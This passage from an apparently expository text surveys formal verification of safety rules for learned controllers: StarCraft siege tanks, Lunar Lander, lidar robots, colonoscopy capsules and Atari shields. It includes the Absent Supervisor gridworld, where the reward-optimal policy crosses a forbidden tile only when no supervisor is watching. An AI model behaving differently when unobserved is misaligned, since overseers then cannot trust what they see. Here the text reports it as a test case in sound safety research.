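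The designers' repair may make the tank hold its fire more often than it needs to, because lower safety ratings can reduce the bids for shots that the specification permits. Ernest and colleagues tested the repaired tank in a small battle but reported no new score for the training battle, so the repair's effect on performance there is unknown.

### Marines outside the limits

Contraposition makes it easier to see which shots the tank firing specification allows. The tank may fire if at least one of these conditions is true:

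- The splash would not hit a friendly unit.
- The weakest friendly unit in range has a health of 0.15 or less.
- The weakest friendly unit in range has a health of 0.40 or more.
- The controller rates the effectiveness of the shot at 0.75 or more.

The condition for a health of 0.15 or less allows the tank to kill a marine that is already close to death. This happened in the test battle, which had one tank, two marines and six zerglings. The tank fired a safe first shot before the zerglings reached the marines. By the time the tank could fire again, three zerglings surrounded a marine with very little health left, and the second shot killed the marine and two of the zerglings. The repaired tank also fired this shot, which complied with the specification. The caption for the unrepaired tank's battle calls the marine healthy, which contradicts the text, but the specification does not cover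 healthy marines either.

The lower limit oddly removes a marine's protection when its health gets too low. At a health of 0.16, the specification protects the marine from all but the most effective shots. If a zergling's bite reduces its health to 0.14, the tank may fire however little the shot would achieve. The paper does not explain this limit, which is possibly there because a nearly dead marine among zerglings will probably die anyway, so the shot does little extra harm. But the specification has no condition on how many zerglings are nearby, so it also permits the shot when the medivac could still save the marine.

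The upper limit also leaves a gap. If a shell removed half of a marine's full health, a marine at 0.45 would die, even though its health is above the range the specification covers.

A solver that searches only for violations will never report these shots, because the specification permits them. An engineer can find them by querying for a state where the tank fires, the friendly splash is above zero and the lowest friendly health is below 0.15. If the solver finds one, the engineer has to decide whether the shot is acceptable. Removing the lower limit would extend the protection to every marine below 0.40, except when the controller rates the shot as very effective. Ernest and colleagues did not test this version.

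### A specification obeyed in a lost battle

The no-splash specification closes these gaps by protecting every friendly unit, whatever its health. It is also strictly stronger than the tank firing specification, so any controller that satisfies it satisfies both. Ernest and colleagues adjusted the tank's fuzzy rules by hand until JKind proved that the controller satisfied the no-splash specification, then reran the test battle.

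| Tank controller | Marines killed by the tank | Marines killed by zerglings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2 | 0 | won |
| Repaired for the tank firing specification | 1 | 0 | won |
| Repaired for the no-splash specification | 0 | 2 | lost |

The unrepaired tank killed the second marine just before he could kill the last zergling. The tank repaired to meet the tank firing specification held its fire then, and the marine won the battle. The tank that obeyed the no-splash specification fired its safe first shot but held its fire when the zerglings crowded around the first marine. The zerglings killed both marines, and once the zerglings were close to the tank, it could not hit them. These are single battles in a game with random variation, so they show what can happen under each specification but not how often.

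The tank that lost did fire at the start of the battle, so it did not satisfy the specification vacuously. It would pass the check suggested for the shooting game, which tests whether the policy fires in any state. But zerglings have to come close to a marine to attack it, and a shell aimed at them there is likely to splash the marine too. The specification therefore forbids firing during the part of the battle when the marines most need support.

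Requiring the tank to fire whenever a shot's effectiveness is at least 0.75 would not solve this. The tank firing specification permits all such shots, but the requirement would conflict with the no-splash specification, which forbids those that would also hit a friendly unit.

Ernest and colleagues defend strict specifications by comparing them to speed limits, which cars must obey even though they slow the journey. The comparison works if the purpose is to ensure that the tank itself never harms its own side. It works less well if the purpose is to keep the marines alive, because in this battle the no-splash specification led to the deaths of the marines it was supposed to protect, not just a delay.

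### Proofs about inputs and proofs about battles

When JKind checks a specification, each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The check is step-wise and does not model how zerglings move or how fast the tank reloads. Ernest and colleagues state that they verified only properties of the controller itself.

The proof for the no-splash specification shows that the firing bid stays below 0.5 whenever the input for friendly splash is above zero. Concluding that the tank never harms a friendly unit requires two further assumptions. One is that the software calculates the splash correctly. If it overlooks a friendly marine at the edge of the blast, the input is zero and the tank may fire.

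The other assumption is that a low bid stops the tank from firing. Siege tanks in StarCraft II have no built-in way to hold their fire, so in the test battles the designers placed a building off-screen and had the tank shoot at it when no bid was high enough. Without this workaround or a change to how the program controls the game, the tank could keep firing despite a low bid, even though the proof about the bid would still be valid.

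Proving anything about the result of a battle would require a model of the game. JKind can analyse systems that change over time, but here it analysed only the controller. Ernest and colleagues propose also modelling the damage from each attack, the reloading times and the movement of the units. A solver could then check whether the marines' side can lose any units, or prove that a certain number always survive. The researchers expect this to be much harder than checking the controller alone.

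Such a model could also guide the repairs. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, a method that analyses the states a controller and its environment can reach together and derives repair constraints from them. For the siege tank, such a repair could account for what happens to the marines after the tank holds its fire, whereas the edits in the StarCraft II study changed only the bid at a single moment.

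## Lunar Lander and grid worlds: searching a policy for violations

A neural network is hard to correct by hand, unlike the StarCraft tank's fuzzy rules, but more training can change it. *Introspection Learning* (Serrano and Warren, 2019) describes an early method for turning counterexamples into training data. While a policy is still learning, a solver looks for states in which the policy would choose an action specified as bad. Training then continues on those states with a penalty, so the policy can learn from mistakes it never made in the environment.

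### From counterexample to training example

The method works with training algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each record in the buffer contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state. The algorithm repeatedly draws records from the buffer and adjusts the network to fit them. The buffer can also hold records of steps that never took place.

Before training, the engineer writes a set of queries, each of which combines a region of states with an action that would be bad there. The engineer also sets a schedule for the queries and a cut-off for the average reward. Training then proceeds as follows:

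1. The controller plays one episode, a run from start to finish, and the training algorithm updates the policy as usual.
2. If a query is due and the recent average reward is still below the cut-off, the program passes the current network and the queries to the solver.
3. For each query, the solver returns a state in which the policy selects the bad action, proves that there is none, or runs out of time.
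4. The program adds each returned state to the buffer together with the bad action, a large negative reward and a mark that the episode ended there.
5. Training resumes, and the network learns to give the bad action a low score in that state and, usually, in similar ones.

The queries stop once the average reward reaches the cut-off, because Serrano and Warren found the extra records most useful early on, when the policy is poor. The false ending in step 4 distorts the task. A simulator could supply the real reward and next state instead, but Serrano and Warren were interested in applications where gathering experience is risky or expensive.

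### The lander's rule

In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem, a craft with three engines has to land on a pad. The policy observes eight values: the horizontal and vertical position, the two matching speeds, the angle, the rate of rotation, and whether each of the two legs touches the ground. The landing zone runs from x = −0.25 to x = 0.25, and the rule is

□(|x| > 0.25 → not move further away)

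Serrano and Warren used queries to search for violations of this rule. They divided the area outside the landing zone into boxes and queried each box separately to get many different examples. They ran these queries every 100 episodes and gave each returned state a reward of −100.

They trained 20 policies this way and, as a baseline, 20 with the same learning algorithm alone. With the queries, the controller solved the task after 893 episodes on average, where "solved" means an average reward of at least 200 over 100 episodes. On average, the baseline did not solve it within 500,000 steps.

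Serrano and Warren saved the networks at four points during training and ran two sets of queries on them to compare how well the policies obeyed the rule. The first set came from the queries used in training, and the second was a different selection.

| Queries | Policies | Proved free of violations | Violation found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | Baseline | 6.3% | 68.1% | 25.6% |
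| First set | Introspection Learning | 24.0% | 42.1% | 34.0% |
| Second set | Baseline | 83.3% | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Second set | Introspection Learning | 85.3% | 0.6% | 14.2% |

On the first set of queries, the solver found violations less often with Introspection Learning in 14 of the 20 pairs of runs, equally often in three and more often in three. In the best pair, the share of queries with a violation fell from 75 per cent to zero, and the solver proved 79 per cent free of violations. On average, the solver still found violations in 42.1 per cent of these queries, although the policies had trained against them.

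On the second set, the proved share differs by only two percentage points. The baseline left little room for improvement there, since the solver found violations in only 1.4 per cent of its queries. Serrano and Warren stress that the gain depends on which queries the engineer chooses for training.

### Time-outs and false violations

The solver had five seconds per query during training and ten during the evaluation. A time-out leaves the answer unknown, so an engineer has to count the query as unproved. On the first set, if every reported violation is real, the share of queries without a violation is between 24.0 and 57.9 per cent for Introspection Learning and between 6.3 and 31.9 per cent for the baseline, depending on how the timed-out queries would have ended. The ranges overlap, so those queries could reverse the ranking, but only if most of Introspection Learning's had violations and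 most of the baseline's did not.

A policy with fewer violations may produce harder queries and so more time-outs, because a solver can stop at the first violation it finds but has to cover the whole region to prove there are none. According to Marzari and colleagues, a common remedy is to split the region into smaller parts until each gives a clear result.

Some of the reported violations may also be false. The lander's network uses the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve, in its hidden units, and Serrano and Warren chose the solver dReal because it can handle such curves. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) set out the theory behind dReal in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. For some kinds of nonlinear constraint, such as those with sines, no program can always decide exactly whether a solution exists. Their procedure therefore determines either that the constraints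 have no solution or that they have one when relaxed by a small number δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

If the lander's outward action scores 0.0005 below the best permitted action throughout some box, the policy never selects it there. With δ = 0.001, the solver may still report a violation, because shifting the scores by that much would create one. When the solver reports "no solution", however, the original constraints have none, because any real violation would also satisfy the relaxed constraints. Gao and colleagues argue that near-violations are still worth knowing about, since a system that a tiny disturbance would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice.

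Running the network once on the returned state shows whether a violation is real. This check also matters for training, because the algorithm stores the state with the action the policy actually selects there. Without the check, the algorithm could apply the −100 penalty to a permitted action.

### When the penalty changes the task

Serrano and Warren prove that an added penalty does not teach the controller to solve a different problem from the one the designer set, provided two assumptions hold. The first is that the rule can be written as a list of forbidden state-action pairs, as any action rule can. The second, "strong compatibility", is that every optimal policy for the original task already obeys the rule.

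The theorem changes the task so that every forbidden pair (s, a) ends the episode with the reward

r†(s, a) = −1 + min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and the minimum is over all policies the controller might follow afterwards. The penalty is one point worse than the lowest of these expected totals. Under the two assumptions, the original and changed tasks have the same optimal policies.

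The proof uses the fact that a policy that obeys the rule never receives a changed reward, so its total reward is the same in both tasks. The original optimal policies obey the rule by assumption, and the change only lowers the reward for forbidden actions, so these policies remain optimal. A policy that selects a forbidden action in some state now earns less from that state onward than an optimal policy, so it cannot be optimal in the changed task.

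Cliff Walk, a small grid world, meets the assumptions. The controller must reach a goal without entering a row of cliff cells. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering the cliff gives −100 and ends the episode. A program can check every cell above the cliff, so no solver is needed. Serrano and Warren ran this check at every training step and added a record with a reward of −100 wherever the policy would step off. These records match the real rewards, so the task stays the same.

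They also counted, at every step, the cells from which the policy would enter the cliff. Over five training runs, the count averaged 112 with the added records and 29,501 without them. It covers choices the policy would have made, most of which the controller never had the chance to carry out. Learning took about as long either way, at 208 episodes with the records and 229 without.

Absent Supervisor, a grid world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), breaks the second assumption. A short path to the goal crosses a punishment tile, and a longer one avoids it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the controller can observe whether it is. The controller loses 30 points for crossing the tile when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, but the designers want it to take the long path every time. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from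 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short path without a supervisor earns a visible reward of 47 and a score of 17 with the hidden penalty.

Each extra step loses a point, so with no supervisor the optimal policy crosses the tile. This breaks the rule "never enter the punishment tile", so the theorem does not apply. Serrano and Warren added records with a reward of −100 for entering the tile. The resulting policy avoided the tile even when the supervisor was absent, while the baseline policy crossed it. The penalty was useful because it changed which policy was optimal, but the engineers could add it only because they already knew which tile to penalize.

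Lunar Lander may break the assumption in a more harmful way. A craft at x = 0.4 that is moving quickly towards the pad may have to brake with an engine that pushes it outwards. If the query treats that thrust as "moving away", the penalty discourages a sensible landing. The fixed penalty of −100 also differs from the one in the theorem. In a state where even the best policy would lose 150 points, the forbidden action looks better because it ends the episode at −100.

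### Violations in states that never occur

The solver searches every combination of values that the query allows. It could return a state in which the lander is high above the ground with both legs touching the surface, unless the query excludes it. The policy may well select a forbidden action in that state, but no run will include it. The solver could also return states that are physically possible but that the policy never steers the lander into. Serrano and Warren acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a returned state is reachable.

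In a typical run, the solver proved more queries free of violations at the start of training than at the end, as if the policy had forgotten part of what it had learned. By the end of training, the policies were usually very good at landing, so Serrano and Warren suggest that the forgetting probably affected states the craft no longer visited. This explanation is plausible, but a step-wise check cannot confirm it.

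Even a violation in a reachable state may not lead to a crash, since the craft may drift outwards briefly and then return. Obeying the rule does not guarantee a landing either, because the rule does not limit vertical speed. A craft can obey it throughout and still crash by falling straight onto the pad. If the rule covers only engine thrust, a craft that drifts off sideways with its engines off also obeys it.

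### Searching whole runs

A tester can avoid impossible states by choosing only the start of a run and letting the policy control the rest. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) test policies this way in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their method tries difficult starts first, such as a high initial speed in Lunar Lander, and spreads the remaining tests widely, because a policy may pass a hard test and fail an easier one. Across their benchmarks, it cut testing effort by more than half compared with random starts. Every failure it finds comes from a run that can happen, but finding no failures doesn't prove that the policy has none.

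Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, combine a formal check with a search for varied failures. They first group states from recorded runs into a small graph of the policy's behaviour. The model checker Storm then tests whether the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state meets a required minimum. Because the graph may omit rare events, they also search from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk. If the recordings already cover a state well, the search alters that state to reach less familiar ones.

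In two navigation tasks, Maze and Navigation2, this search flagged 94 and 86 violations, while Storm alone found between 5 and 11 in each environment. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, the search found more varied failures than a rival method, DRLFuzz, with an average distance between failures of 71.5 against 35.0, although DRLFuzz found the most violations there, 100. DRLFuzz found more varied failures in Navigation2, with an average distance of 11.4 against 5.2, and slightly more varied ones in Maze.

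The counts should be treated with caution because the search flags a violation whenever a learned estimate of risk exceeds a threshold, even if no accident follows. The flagged state may also be an altered one that no run would reach, which is the same problem Introspection Learning has. Still, the search shows that finding no violations with Storm can be weak evidence of safety. After Le and colleagues added a shield that switches to a safer policy when the estimated risk is high, Storm found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still flagged 63 in one and 57 in the other.

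Serrano and Warren had suggested a different remedy, tracing a violation back to the earlier choices that led to it. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) do this for decision-tree policies. Their program uses a model of the environment to calculate which states the policy can reach at each step from all permitted starts. It slightly overestimates these sets of states, so, as with dReal, a proof of safety is reliable but a reported violation may be false.

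A controller learns little about avoiding an accident from a state in which it has already happened. In CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole, the program therefore goes back ten steps from each violation and starts about half of the new training episodes there. This raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. Before this extra training, one policy with a nearly perfect reward was proved safe for only 27 steps. In MountainCarContinuous, a car had to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned policies that failed this check into policies with a complete proof.

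## A mobile robot: do not drive towards an obstacle

A small wheeled robot often has to reach a target without a map. It measures distances with a lidar, which sends out laser beams and detects their reflections, and it receives the direction and distance of the target. An engineer who wants to prevent collisions can start with the rule "obstacle directly ahead → not forward". To check the rule, the engineer has to decide which sensor readings count as an obstacle directly ahead. That choice affects both the result of the check and what the engineer can conclude from it about collisions.

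### The rule as a box of sensor readings

Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule for a robot with five lidar readings, x₀ to x₄, and two values for the target's position, x₅ and x₆. A low lidar reading means that something is close. The state condition gives each input a range:

| Input | Range | Meaning |
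|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 to 0.05 | obstacle directly ahead |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.03 to 0.08 | obstacle close on both sides of the middle beam |
| x₀, x₄ | 0.95 to 1 | nothing near the outer beams |
| x₅, x₆ | −1 to 1 | target anywhere |

The limit is 0.05 because the robot, even at top speed, cannot hit an obstacle further away than that in its next move. The target can be anywhere because the rule must also hold when the target is behind the obstacle, which is when driving forward looks most attractive.

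Together, the ranges form a seven-dimensional box, which is the rule's input region. The rule applies only if all seven values are within their ranges.

### Scoring lowest and not being selected

The second half of the printed rule is y₀ < y₁, y₂, where y₀ is the score for driving forward and y₁ and y₂ are the scores for the other two actions, taken here as turning left and right. Read literally, this requires forward to have the lowest score of the three. But the paper explains the condition as never selecting forward, which requires only that one of the turns scores higher. The two readings differ when forward comes second:

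| Forward | Left | Right | Selected action | Forward not selected? | Forward lowest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | forward | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right | yes | **no** |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right | yes | yes |

A proof of the literal formula is still useful, because the controller never selects an action with the lowest score. But a counterexample may be a false alarm. In the second row, for example, the robot correctly turns away from the obstacle.

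*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) prints the same formula, but its algorithm counts a violation only when the policy selects the forbidden action. The scores in the first row are that paper's example. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) describes the condition correctly for a robot arm, where the score for the forbidden rotation must be lower than at least one of the others. The two readings are the same when there are only two actions.

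### Bounding the scores

Engineers use interval bounds as well as solvers to check such rules. A program calculates the lowest and highest score that each action could have anywhere in the input region.

Suppose a robot has a single sensor that measures the distance x, in centimetres, to an obstacle ahead, and the rule forbids driving forward when x is at most 4. The network has two hidden units, with outputs h₁ = x and h₂ = max(0, x − 4). The score for driving forward is h₁, and the score for turning is 3 + h₁ − h₂.

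For distances from 0 to 4, forward scores between 0 and 4 and turning scores between 3 and 7. The rule would be proved if forward's highest score were below turning's lowest, but the ranges overlap, so comparing them is inconclusive. Turning still scores 3 points more than forward at every distance. You can't tell this from the ranges alone because they don't show which scores occur together. Forward scores 4 only at a distance of 4, where turning scores 7.

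Splitting the region solves the problem. From 0 to 2, forward scores at most 2 and turning at least 3. From 2 to 4, forward scores at most 4 and turning at least 5. The policy therefore satisfies the rule in both halves.

Now suppose the rule covers distances up to 8 centimetres. The program gets these bounds:

| Distance (cm) | Forward | Turning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | −1 to 11 | undecided |
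| 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 7 | undecided |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | obeys |
| 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 5 to 7 | obeys |
| 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 11 | undecided |
| 7.75 to 8 | 7.75 to 8 | 6.75 to 7.25 | breaks the rule |

In the first row, the bounds for turning are also too wide, because its true scores run only from 3 to 7. The lower bound of −1 comes from combining h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 4, which no single distance produces. Smaller pieces reduce this error too. With pieces a quarter of a centimetre wide, the program proves that the policy obeys the rule up to 6.5 centimetres and breaks it from 7.5 to 8, but leaves the pieces in between undecided. The policy switches at 7, where both actions score 7, and pieces that touch this point stay undecided however small they are. The state x = 8, where forward scores 8 and turning 7, is a counterexample.

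Bounding the difference between the scores can save some of this work. The score for turning minus the score for going forward is 3 − h₂, which is 3 for all distances up to 4, so the shorter rule needs no split. Marchesini and colleagues add a layer of such differences to their network, but apply it to sampled states instead of intervals.

A real robot has more inputs. The navigation robot in the 2020 paper has 21, and halving the range of each one once would divide the input space into 2²¹ pieces, about two million.

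### The violation rate

The violation rate is the share of a rule's input region in which the policy breaks the rule. In the example with 8 centimetres, the policy breaks it between 7 and 8, so the rate is 12.5 per cent. With quarter-centimetre pieces, the program can only place the rate between 6.25 and 18.75 per cent. The lower bound includes only the pieces where the policy certainly breaks the rule, and the upper bound adds the undecided ones.

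The rate helps compare policies that all break a rule somewhere, but Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli warn that it is not the probability of a violation in use, because some states occur more often than others. In the example, a robot that approaches a wall from further away enters the region at 8 centimetres and breaks the rule every time, despite the rate of 12.5 per cent. If it broke the rule only between 0 and 1 centimetre, the rate would be the same, but the robot would turn before getting that close and could break the rule only if something suddenly appeared in front of it.

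Exact bounds take a long time to compute, so the 2020 paper estimates them. For each piece of the region, it runs the network on a sample of states and uses the lowest and highest scores as the bounds. These bounds can be too narrow because the sample may miss the extremes, whereas formal methods can give bounds that are too wide. In one comparison, the true range of an output was about 0.0091 wide. Sampling with 20 samples gave a width of 0.0063, and Neurify, a formal tool, gave 11 before splitting the region.

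Neurify took 240 to 363 seconds on three rules for the ACAS aircraft collision-avoidance networks. According to the paper, the sampling method was 400 to 726 per cent faster and its estimates were within 1 per cent. That is accurate enough for ranking policies, but narrow bounds can make two overlapping score ranges look separate. The method therefore cannot prove that a rule holds, which is why the authors call it "semi-formal".

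They used it to follow a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, through training. The safe rate, the share of the region where the policy obeys the rules, was high early on, when the controllers in all the paper's tasks tended to stay still or near their starting point. It fell later, after many successful runs, although the TurtleBot3 still reached its targets. Around epoch 25,000, the policy had begun to try shorter paths closer to obstacles. An engineer who chose a policy by its success rate alone would have missed this change.

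### Dangers outside the box

A violation rate of zero shows only that the policy obeys the rule inside the input region. The box in the 2023 example covers a narrow set of situations. If x₂ is 0.04 and x₁ is 0.02, the obstacle on one side of the middle beam is too close for the state to be in the box, because 0.02 is below the range for x₁, and the policy may drive forward. The state is also outside the box if an outer beam reads 0.9 because a wall is some distance away.

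The rule's ranges for the lidar readings other than x₂ are each 0.05 wide. If every reading can take any value from 0 to 1, the box contains only 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000, of the combinations with an obstacle within 0.05 directly ahead. Neighbouring beams usually hit the same object, so the box probably covers a larger share of real encounters, but the rule still leaves out most ways of approaching an obstacle.

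The engineer could drop the ranges for the other four beams, so that the rule applied whenever x₂ was at most 0.05. This would close both gaps, but the policy would have to obey the rule in many more states, and the checker would have to search a much larger region. The robot's corner could still hit an obstacle beside the middle beam.

*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) searches for the edge of the region by looking for "breakpoints", the values at which a small change to a rule turns a proof into a counterexample. The program tries a value halfway between one that passes and one that fails, keeps the half that contains the change, and repeats. For the toy robot, such a search would start with 4 centimetres, which passes, and 8, which fails, and close in on 7.

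A breakpoint gives the distance up to which the policy obeys the rule, but not the distance the robot needs to avoid a collision. If the robot needs 5 centimetres, the toy policy has a margin of 2 centimetres. If it needs 9, the policy is unsafe, even though the proof for distances up to 6 is valid. The required distance must be calculated from the robot's speed and brakes, as in the car example later.

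### Collecting rules from collisions

Writing a box for every danger by hand is impractical, especially when obstacles move. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli therefore developed a method called CROP, which creates rules from collisions during training:

1. When the robot collides, the program looks up the state just before the collision and the action the robot took there.
2. It draws a small box around that state and adds a rule that forbids the action inside the box.
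3. If the new rule resembles an earlier one for the same action, the program merges them into one box that contains both.
4. It samples states from the boxes and calculates how often the current policy would choose the forbidden action.
5. It subtracts this estimated violation rate from the reward.

The program clears its list of rules at the start of each episode to keep the list from growing too long. The penalty gives training more information than the collision alone, because it also covers nearby states that the robot has not visited.

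Merging two boxes can add states that were in neither, so the merged rule may forbid an action in states where it is harmless. For example, if one box covers front and left readings from 0 to 0.05 and another covers both from 0.05 to 0.1, the merged box covers both from 0 to 0.1, and half of its area was in neither original box. With more inputs, the added share can be much larger.

The method also always bases its rule on the last action before a collision. If a moving obstacle hits a robot that is standing still, CROP creates a rule against standing still, although the mistake may have been to stop there several steps earlier. Marchesini and colleagues, who had already used collisions to add rules to a hand-written set, point out that the generated rule forbids only one action even if several would be unsafe in that state, so a policy could obey the rule and still choose an action that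 leads to a collision.

The experiments with CROP used a simulated robot with 21 laser readings and six actions, including standing still. The researchers compared four training methods, with ten runs each. They trained the policies among fixed or moving obstacles, checked them formally against five hand-written rules, and tested them in an unfamiliar arena. The formal columns below show the sum of the five rules' average violation rates, in per cent.

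| Training method | Formal check, moving obstacles | Formal check, fixed obstacles | Successes in new arena | Collisions in new arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each collision | 2.17 | 2.58 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Limit on collisions | 2.03 | 2.22 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Penalty from hand-written rules | 1.83 | 1.89 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Penalty from collected rules (CROP) | 1.66 | 1.74 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

CROP did best in every column. Surprisingly, policies trained with the hand-written rules came second in both formal checks but had by far the most collisions in the new arena. Policies trained with just a penalty for each collision came last in both checks but had only 2.4 collisions. A low violation rate on the hand-written rules was therefore a poor predictor of collisions in the new arena.

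The figure of 84.9 may overstate the number of separate accidents. In training, the robot could pass through obstacles. If the same was true in the new arena, one robot stuck inside an obstacle would still be a serious failure, but it could have added many collisions to the count.

The paper also converts differences in violation rates during training into "fewer collisions". The largest figure, 11,740, is 5.87 per cent of 200,000 sampled points. It is a count of sampled states in which the policy would have chosen a forbidden action, not of accidents avoided, because the robot may never have visited most of those states.

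Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues developed the approach further in *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They call the penalty a "violation value" and estimate it from samples with a probabilistic guarantee. They report that, on standard benchmarks and real-world navigation tasks, it reduced the number of unsafe states the controllers encountered and improved performance compared with existing methods.

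If the true violation rate is 0.03 per cent, the chance that 10,000 independent random states include no violations is 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An engineer who finds no violations in 10,000 samples can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.03 per cent. Any remaining violations could still be in the states the robot visits most.

### Switching the shield on only where necessary

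A shield normally has to check every decision, which takes computing time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) reduce this time with verification-guided shielding. Before the robot starts work, verification tools divide the input region into parts where the policy is safe and parts where it may not be. The method then groups the possibly unsafe parts into a more compact description. While the robot runs, it compares each state with this description and calls the shield only if the state might be unsafe.

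For the toy robot with the 8-centimetre rule and quarter-centimetre pieces, the shield could stay off up to 6.5 centimetres. It would have to be on from 6.5 to 8 because an undecided piece could contain a violation, even though the policy breaks the rule only above 7.

The paper reports a significant reduction in computation time, but the reduction for a particular robot depends on how often it is in a flagged region. Suppose the shield takes 20 milliseconds per decision and looking up the region takes 1. If the robot is in a flagged region for a tenth of its decisions, the average falls from 20 milliseconds to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. In a crowded room, where it might be in a flagged region for nine tenths of its decisions, the average falls only to 19. The longest delay for a single decision rises to 21 milliseconds, and it occurs near obstacles, where the robot has the least time to react.

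The verification step is worthwhile even for a policy that seems safe in tests. Corsi and colleagues found counterexamples in policies that had completed 100 trials without a collision. By the same calculation as before, 100 such trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that the policy collides in fewer than about 3 per cent of trials. For their mapless navigation robot, however, the researchers skipped the formal proof of the safe parts and relied on sampling alone, which leaves a small chance that the shield is off where the policy breaks its rule.

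Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) also start from unsafe regions found by verification, but use them to build a safety layer for any policy. The layer is based on a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is negative if the state is unsafe. The layer adjusts the robot's actions to keep this number from falling below zero.

### Which way to turn instead

A rule against driving forward does not specify what the robot should do instead. Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this gap in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*. They trained policies to steer a simulated camera capsule through models of the human colon. The capsule moves forward at a constant 3 millimetres per second, and the policy can turn it up, down, left or right, or choose "center" to stop it turning.

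The policy observes a four-by-four grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. A bright area suggests a nearby wall, because walls reflect the camera's light strongly at close range. Each of four rules covers one edge of the image. If the squares along that edge are between 0.8 and 1 and the others are between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not turn in that direction.

The researchers checked 300 policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 300 trained with a limit on contact with the wall. They had selected these for their high success rates and few collisions. The table shows how many policies broke each rule:

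| Bright edge | Ordinary training | With a limit on wall contact |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 300 | 221 |
| Lower | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that obeyed all four rules** | **0** | **3** |

Both methods reached the end of the colon 100 per cent of the time, so the success rate could not show which policies obeyed the rules. Limiting wall contact helped, but 297 of the 300 policies still broke at least one rule. The researchers suggest that the policies may rarely have encountered a bright upper edge in training. In one policy, changing a single square by 0.18 switched the action from safe to dangerous. Because training alone was so unreliable, the researchers propose training many policies and using only one that passes every check.

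Corsi and colleagues deliberately left the choice of a safe action open so that the policy could find new and better ways through the colon. But if the upper edge is bright, the policy may obey the rule by choosing "center", which moves the capsule straight ahead, possibly into the wall. The capsule cannot stop, so none of its five actions lets it wait safely.

The rules also leave out some of the most worrying images. If the capsule faces the wall directly, all sixteen squares may be bright, and none of the four rules applies because each requires the rest of the image to be dark. A single square with a brightness of 0.7 also puts an image outside all four rules, since that value is in neither of the permitted ranges. The paper calls the three policies that passed "completely safe", but this is true only with respect to the four rules.

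An engineer could add an obligation to take a specific action. In the 2020 navigation study, the TurtleBot3 must turn right if one obstacle is too close on the left and another is in front, wherever the target is. This prevents the robot from choosing another bad action, but turning right is wrong if there is also an obstacle on the right. The robot cannot stop either, because it moves at a constant speed. The engineer would have to add a condition that the right side is clear, and then decide what the robot should do when it is not.

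## Atari games: from single actions to outcomes

An action rule prevents harm only if the controller can still avoid the harm when the rule applies. Games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, include clear examples of rules that apply in time and rules that apply too late. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Wijk wrote a library of safety properties for these games, checked trained controllers against them, and built a shield that looks a few steps ahead.

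### An overheating gun and a missed throw

In Assault, as mentioned earlier, overheating the gun costs a life. Suppose, for illustration, that the gun overheats at a heat of 10, each shot adds 2, and each step without a shot removes 1. The action rule is

□(heat ≥ 8 → not fire)

A controller that starts with a cool gun and obeys this rule never overheats it, because a shot at 7 or below brings the heat to 9 at most. The rule is no stricter than necessary, since every shot it forbids would overheat the gun. The controller can always obey it by waiting. In the real game too, holding fire is still safe in the last frame before the gun would overheat. Holding fire does nothing about the enemies, so a controller that obeys the rule can still lose lives in other ways.

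In Bowling, by contrast, one property, "no-hit", counts a state as unsafe if the ball has missed all the pins, but the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier. A rule about the last action before the miss cannot help, because by then every action leads to the same result. An engineer could write a rule for the throw itself, such as "throw → the aim is good", but would first have to work out which aims hit the pins. A rule in the shooting game required the same kind of prediction for a shot that took three steps to arrive.

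Giacobbe and colleagues call a property "shallow" if a controller that violates it could always have avoided the violation by acting differently within the last 10 frames. Avoiding overheating is a shallow property, and so is staying on the court in the basketball game Double Dunk, where a player who steps off could have moved the other way a few frames earlier. They call a property "minimal" if a controller has to satisfy it to score at least 10 per cent of the human reference level. The no-hit property is minimal but not shallow. Satisfying a minimal property does not guarantee a good score, since a player who never threw the ball would never miss but would score nothing.

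### Forty-three properties and seven controllers

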